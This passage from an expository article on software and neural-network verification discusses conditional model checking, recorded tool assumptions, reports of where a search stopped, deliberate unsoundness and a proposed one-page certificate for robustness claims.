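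In one experiment, the best single analysis solved 37 of 44 programs, while a sequence of analyses solved all 44. This supports combining analyses, but it doesn't show that passing conditions between them helps, because each analysis started afresh. In a second experiment, two analyses run in sequence solved 3 of 24 programs when the first passed no condition to the second, and 22 when it did. Passing a condition also cut the total time from about 19,000 seconds to 3,600. However, 18 of the 24 programs are versions of the same token-ring model, so other software may benefit less.

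### Assumptions that a second tool can check

Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz (2012), in *Collaborative Verification and Testing with Explicit Assumptions*, record each assumption at the place in the code where the tool makes it. Take the earlier program that counts x down to 0. A tool that unrolls the loop once would produce

```
if (x > 0) { x--; }
assumed !(x > 0) as a;
while (x > 0) { x--; }
assert {:verified {a}} x == 0;
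```

The second line records the tool's assumption, named a, that the loop had ended after one pass. The last line records that the tool used assumption a to prove the assertion. If the braces after "verified" were empty, the proof would rest on no assumptions.

CBMC's "assume" discards the runs that break an assumption, but "assumed" keeps them, and the original loop stays in the program for the next tool. That tool has to prove only

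a ∨ (x = 0),

which means that either the assumption was true or the assertion holds anyway. If x starts at 0 or 1, the assumption is true and nothing remains to prove. If x starts at 2 or more, the assumption is false, so the next tool can concentrate on those values. It could find a loop invariant that covers all of them, or test some of them.

In their main example, a method receives two objects that each hold a non-zero number. If the numbers have the same sign, the method flips the sign of the first. It then returns their product, which should be negative. Clousot, a checker for Microsoft's .NET platform, reports no problem because it makes two assumptions unrelated to loops: that the two objects are different and that arithmetic never overflows.

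Either assumption can be false. If the caller passes the same object twice and it holds 3, flipping the sign changes both numbers to −3, and the product is 9. If the numbers are 50,000 and −50,000, the product doesn't fit in 32 bits and comes out as 1,794,967,296. Pex, a tool that generates tests, found only the first error in the original code. When Christakis and colleagues wrote Clousot's assumptions into the code, Pex found both, because each assumption gave it another condition to test.

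Recorded assumptions can also reduce the amount of testing. Christakis and colleagues spent two hours verifying a list class of about 270 lines, then generated tests only for what remained unproved. They needed 58% to 66% fewer tests than Pex produced for the whole class. One small class is weak evidence that ordinary software would see a similar saving. *Guiding Dynamic Symbolic Execution toward Unverified Program Executions*, a follow-up by Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, presents a way to steer test generation towards runs that have not been verified.

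The method records only the compromises that a tool's developers made on purpose. If the tool has a bug, an assertion can have an empty list of assumptions and still be false.

### Showing where the search stopped

A condition can be correct but hard to read. CPAchecker can export its condition as an automaton that tracks which paths it has covered, and a very large automaton may describe only a handful of runs that can happen. *Model Checker Execution Reports* (Castaño, Braberman and colleagues, 2016) therefore lists examples that the program can follow. A "safe cone" is the beginning of a run for which the search covered every possible continuation. A "frontier trace" is the beginning of a run that the search followed and then abandoned.

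Their example is a test of a function called min, which finds the smallest element of an array. The test program sets the array's length to either 20 or 1, fills the array in a loop, and calls min. With a limit of three loop iterations, the report would contain these two entries, simplified here:

```
Safe cone:  length = 1    everything after this was checked
Frontier:   length = 20   fill a[0], a[1], a[2]   search stopped here
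```

The search stops while the program is still filling the longer array, so it never reaches min for that array. The check therefore covers min only on one-element arrays, which have only one possible answer. A reader who saw only "no counterexample found" could not know this.

Castaño and colleagues ran CPAchecker on 68 programs with 15 minutes for each, and one of its analyses left 16 undecided. For 13 of the 16, they could generate a frontier list with an example for every place in the code where the search had stopped. The lists had 1 to 871 traces, with a median of 14. Every list included runs that had stopped before finishing the first pass through the program's main loop. Yet CPAchecker reported line coverage above 85% for 11 of the 16 programs, which is more evidence that line coverage is a poor measure of search depth.

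The safe cones were less useful for these programs. Castaño and colleagues completed the list for 13 programs, and 12 of the lists were empty. CPAchecker searched the ends of runs last, so it had rarely finished searching any part of the program when time ran out. These reports showed users what to check next, but gave them almost nothing they could already rely on. Generating the reports also takes time, sometimes as long as the original search.

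### What tools and standards ask for

Some working tools implement parts of these proposals. CPAchecker has supported conditions since the 2011 paper. *Towards Cooperative Software Verification with Test Generation and Formal Verification* (Lemberger, 2024) lists later research that builds on conditions, including a way to turn existing verifiers into conditional ones and a way to combine test generators. Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs, took a similar approach early on. Its plug-ins try to prove the properties written in the code and then use them as assumptions. The platform tracks each property's status, according to Frama-C's *assume and assert* (2012).

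But a tool can't attach a condition to any of SV-COMP's three verdicts. A tool that has verified 95% of a program must answer UNKNOWN, just like a tool that crashed at the start, so the competition gives developers no reason to report partial results. In October 2025, 36 researchers met to discuss sound program analysis. *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering* (Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group's four most important open problems included standardising the components of such analyses and making their results explainable.

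Aviation has a stricter rule in DO-333, the formal methods supplement to the main standard for aircraft software. Chapman's *Soundness, Evidence and Discipline in High-Assurance Software* quotes the DO-333 requirement that a formal analysis be sound, meaning that it "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true". By this definition, a search that stops after ten steps can count as formal analysis only if its verdict states that limit, and the safety case may then use only that narrower claim. The supplement also calls for applicants to describe and justify the assumptions behind each analysis, which would include a cap on input size.

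The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving the robustness of neural networks. "Guaranteed Safe AI", a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, asks for a certificate that an auditor can check. The certificate should prove that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a "world model", a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The world model is therefore part of the qualifier. The proof doesn't cover anything the world model leaves out, just as the robot certificates held only for a learned approximation of the robot's motion.

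### Gaps that are too costly to close

Some gaps remain because closing them would make the tool useless. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015) write in *In Defense of Soundiness* that they know of no realistic whole-program analysis tool without deliberate gaps. For example, JavaScript's "eval" runs text as code. An analysis that allowed for every possible text would be too imprecise to be useful, so a practical tool may assume "eval" does nothing unless it can work out the text in advance.

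Livshits and colleagues call an analysis "soundy" if it handles most of a language soundly and its remaining gaps are deliberate and clearly identified. They want researchers to accept such analyses, but also to state the gaps prominently and measure their effect. Many papers mention the gaps only in passing, so a casual reader may conclude that the analysis is sound.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer* makes one such measurement for Clousot, comparing the tool's assumptions with what happened when code from six open-source projects ran. Clousot analysed 33% of the methods soundly. Among the rest, 2% to 26% of methods violated an assumption during these runs. The researchers inspected those methods by hand and found no error that Clousot had missed because of a violated assumption. The unsound assumptions seem to have done little harm in these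 projects, although other runs could have violated more of them.

Declaring a gap doesn't always help the reader. Livshits and colleagues point out that "sound except for X" is of little use if X occurs in nearly every real program, as "eval" does in large JavaScript programs. Also, if every certificate carries the same twenty caveats, people will probably stop reading them and miss the one that matters. This is a guess based on how people click through licence agreements, not a measured effect.

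The list can be shorter if the certificate reports what each limit did in that run. A loop limit that no run reached had no effect and can go in an appendix. In almost every set-up that Kolyakov and colleagues checked, no run reached the loop limit, so a standard warning about loop limits would usually be irrelevant. But the tool can't detect that larger inputs are missing, so a cap on input size should appear next to the claim unless someone has proved that larger inputs can't matter.

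### A one-page form

A certificate can present all this on one page with six entries. The example below uses the standard CIFAR-10 image classifier from Kaulen's benchmark, tested with changes of up to 2/255. The verifier was α,β-CROWN.

| Entry | For this network |
|---|---|
| Claim | For each of 6,604 listed test images, the network keeps its correct answer under every change of at most 2/255 to each number. |
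| Cases searched | 10,000 test images. For each image in the claim, the proof covers all allowed changes. |
| Limits, and whether the search reached them | 1,000 seconds per image, reached on 658 images. |
| Unresolved cases | The same 658 images. They may or may not be robust. |
| Tolerance or chance of error | No error from sampling. No stated bound on rounding error, either in the verifier or in the network as deployed. |
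| Independent check | No separately checked proofs. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. |

The claim refers to a list of images because a reader couldn't tell from the total alone whether a particular image is covered. A complete form would also identify the exact network file, the verifier's version and the computer that ran it. Any entry the form's author doesn't know should read "not known", because a reader could mistake a blank for "none".

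A tool could fill in most of this automatically. It can record its own limits and which cases reached them, and a conditional verifier already lists the unresolved cases. A person still has to write down what the test set-up left out and explain why any cap on inputs is acceptable.

Someone can then use the form to write a sentence for the decision maker: "Of 10,000 test photographs, we proved that the network gives the right answer on 6,604 despite small changes, found that it fails on 2,738, and could not decide the other 658." The failures are the 1,646 photographs that the network gets wrong even without changes and the 1,092 counterexamples worked out earlier. The three numbers add up to 10,000, so a reader can check that no photograph is missing. The sentence doesn't cover photographs outside the test set, each of which would need its own proof.
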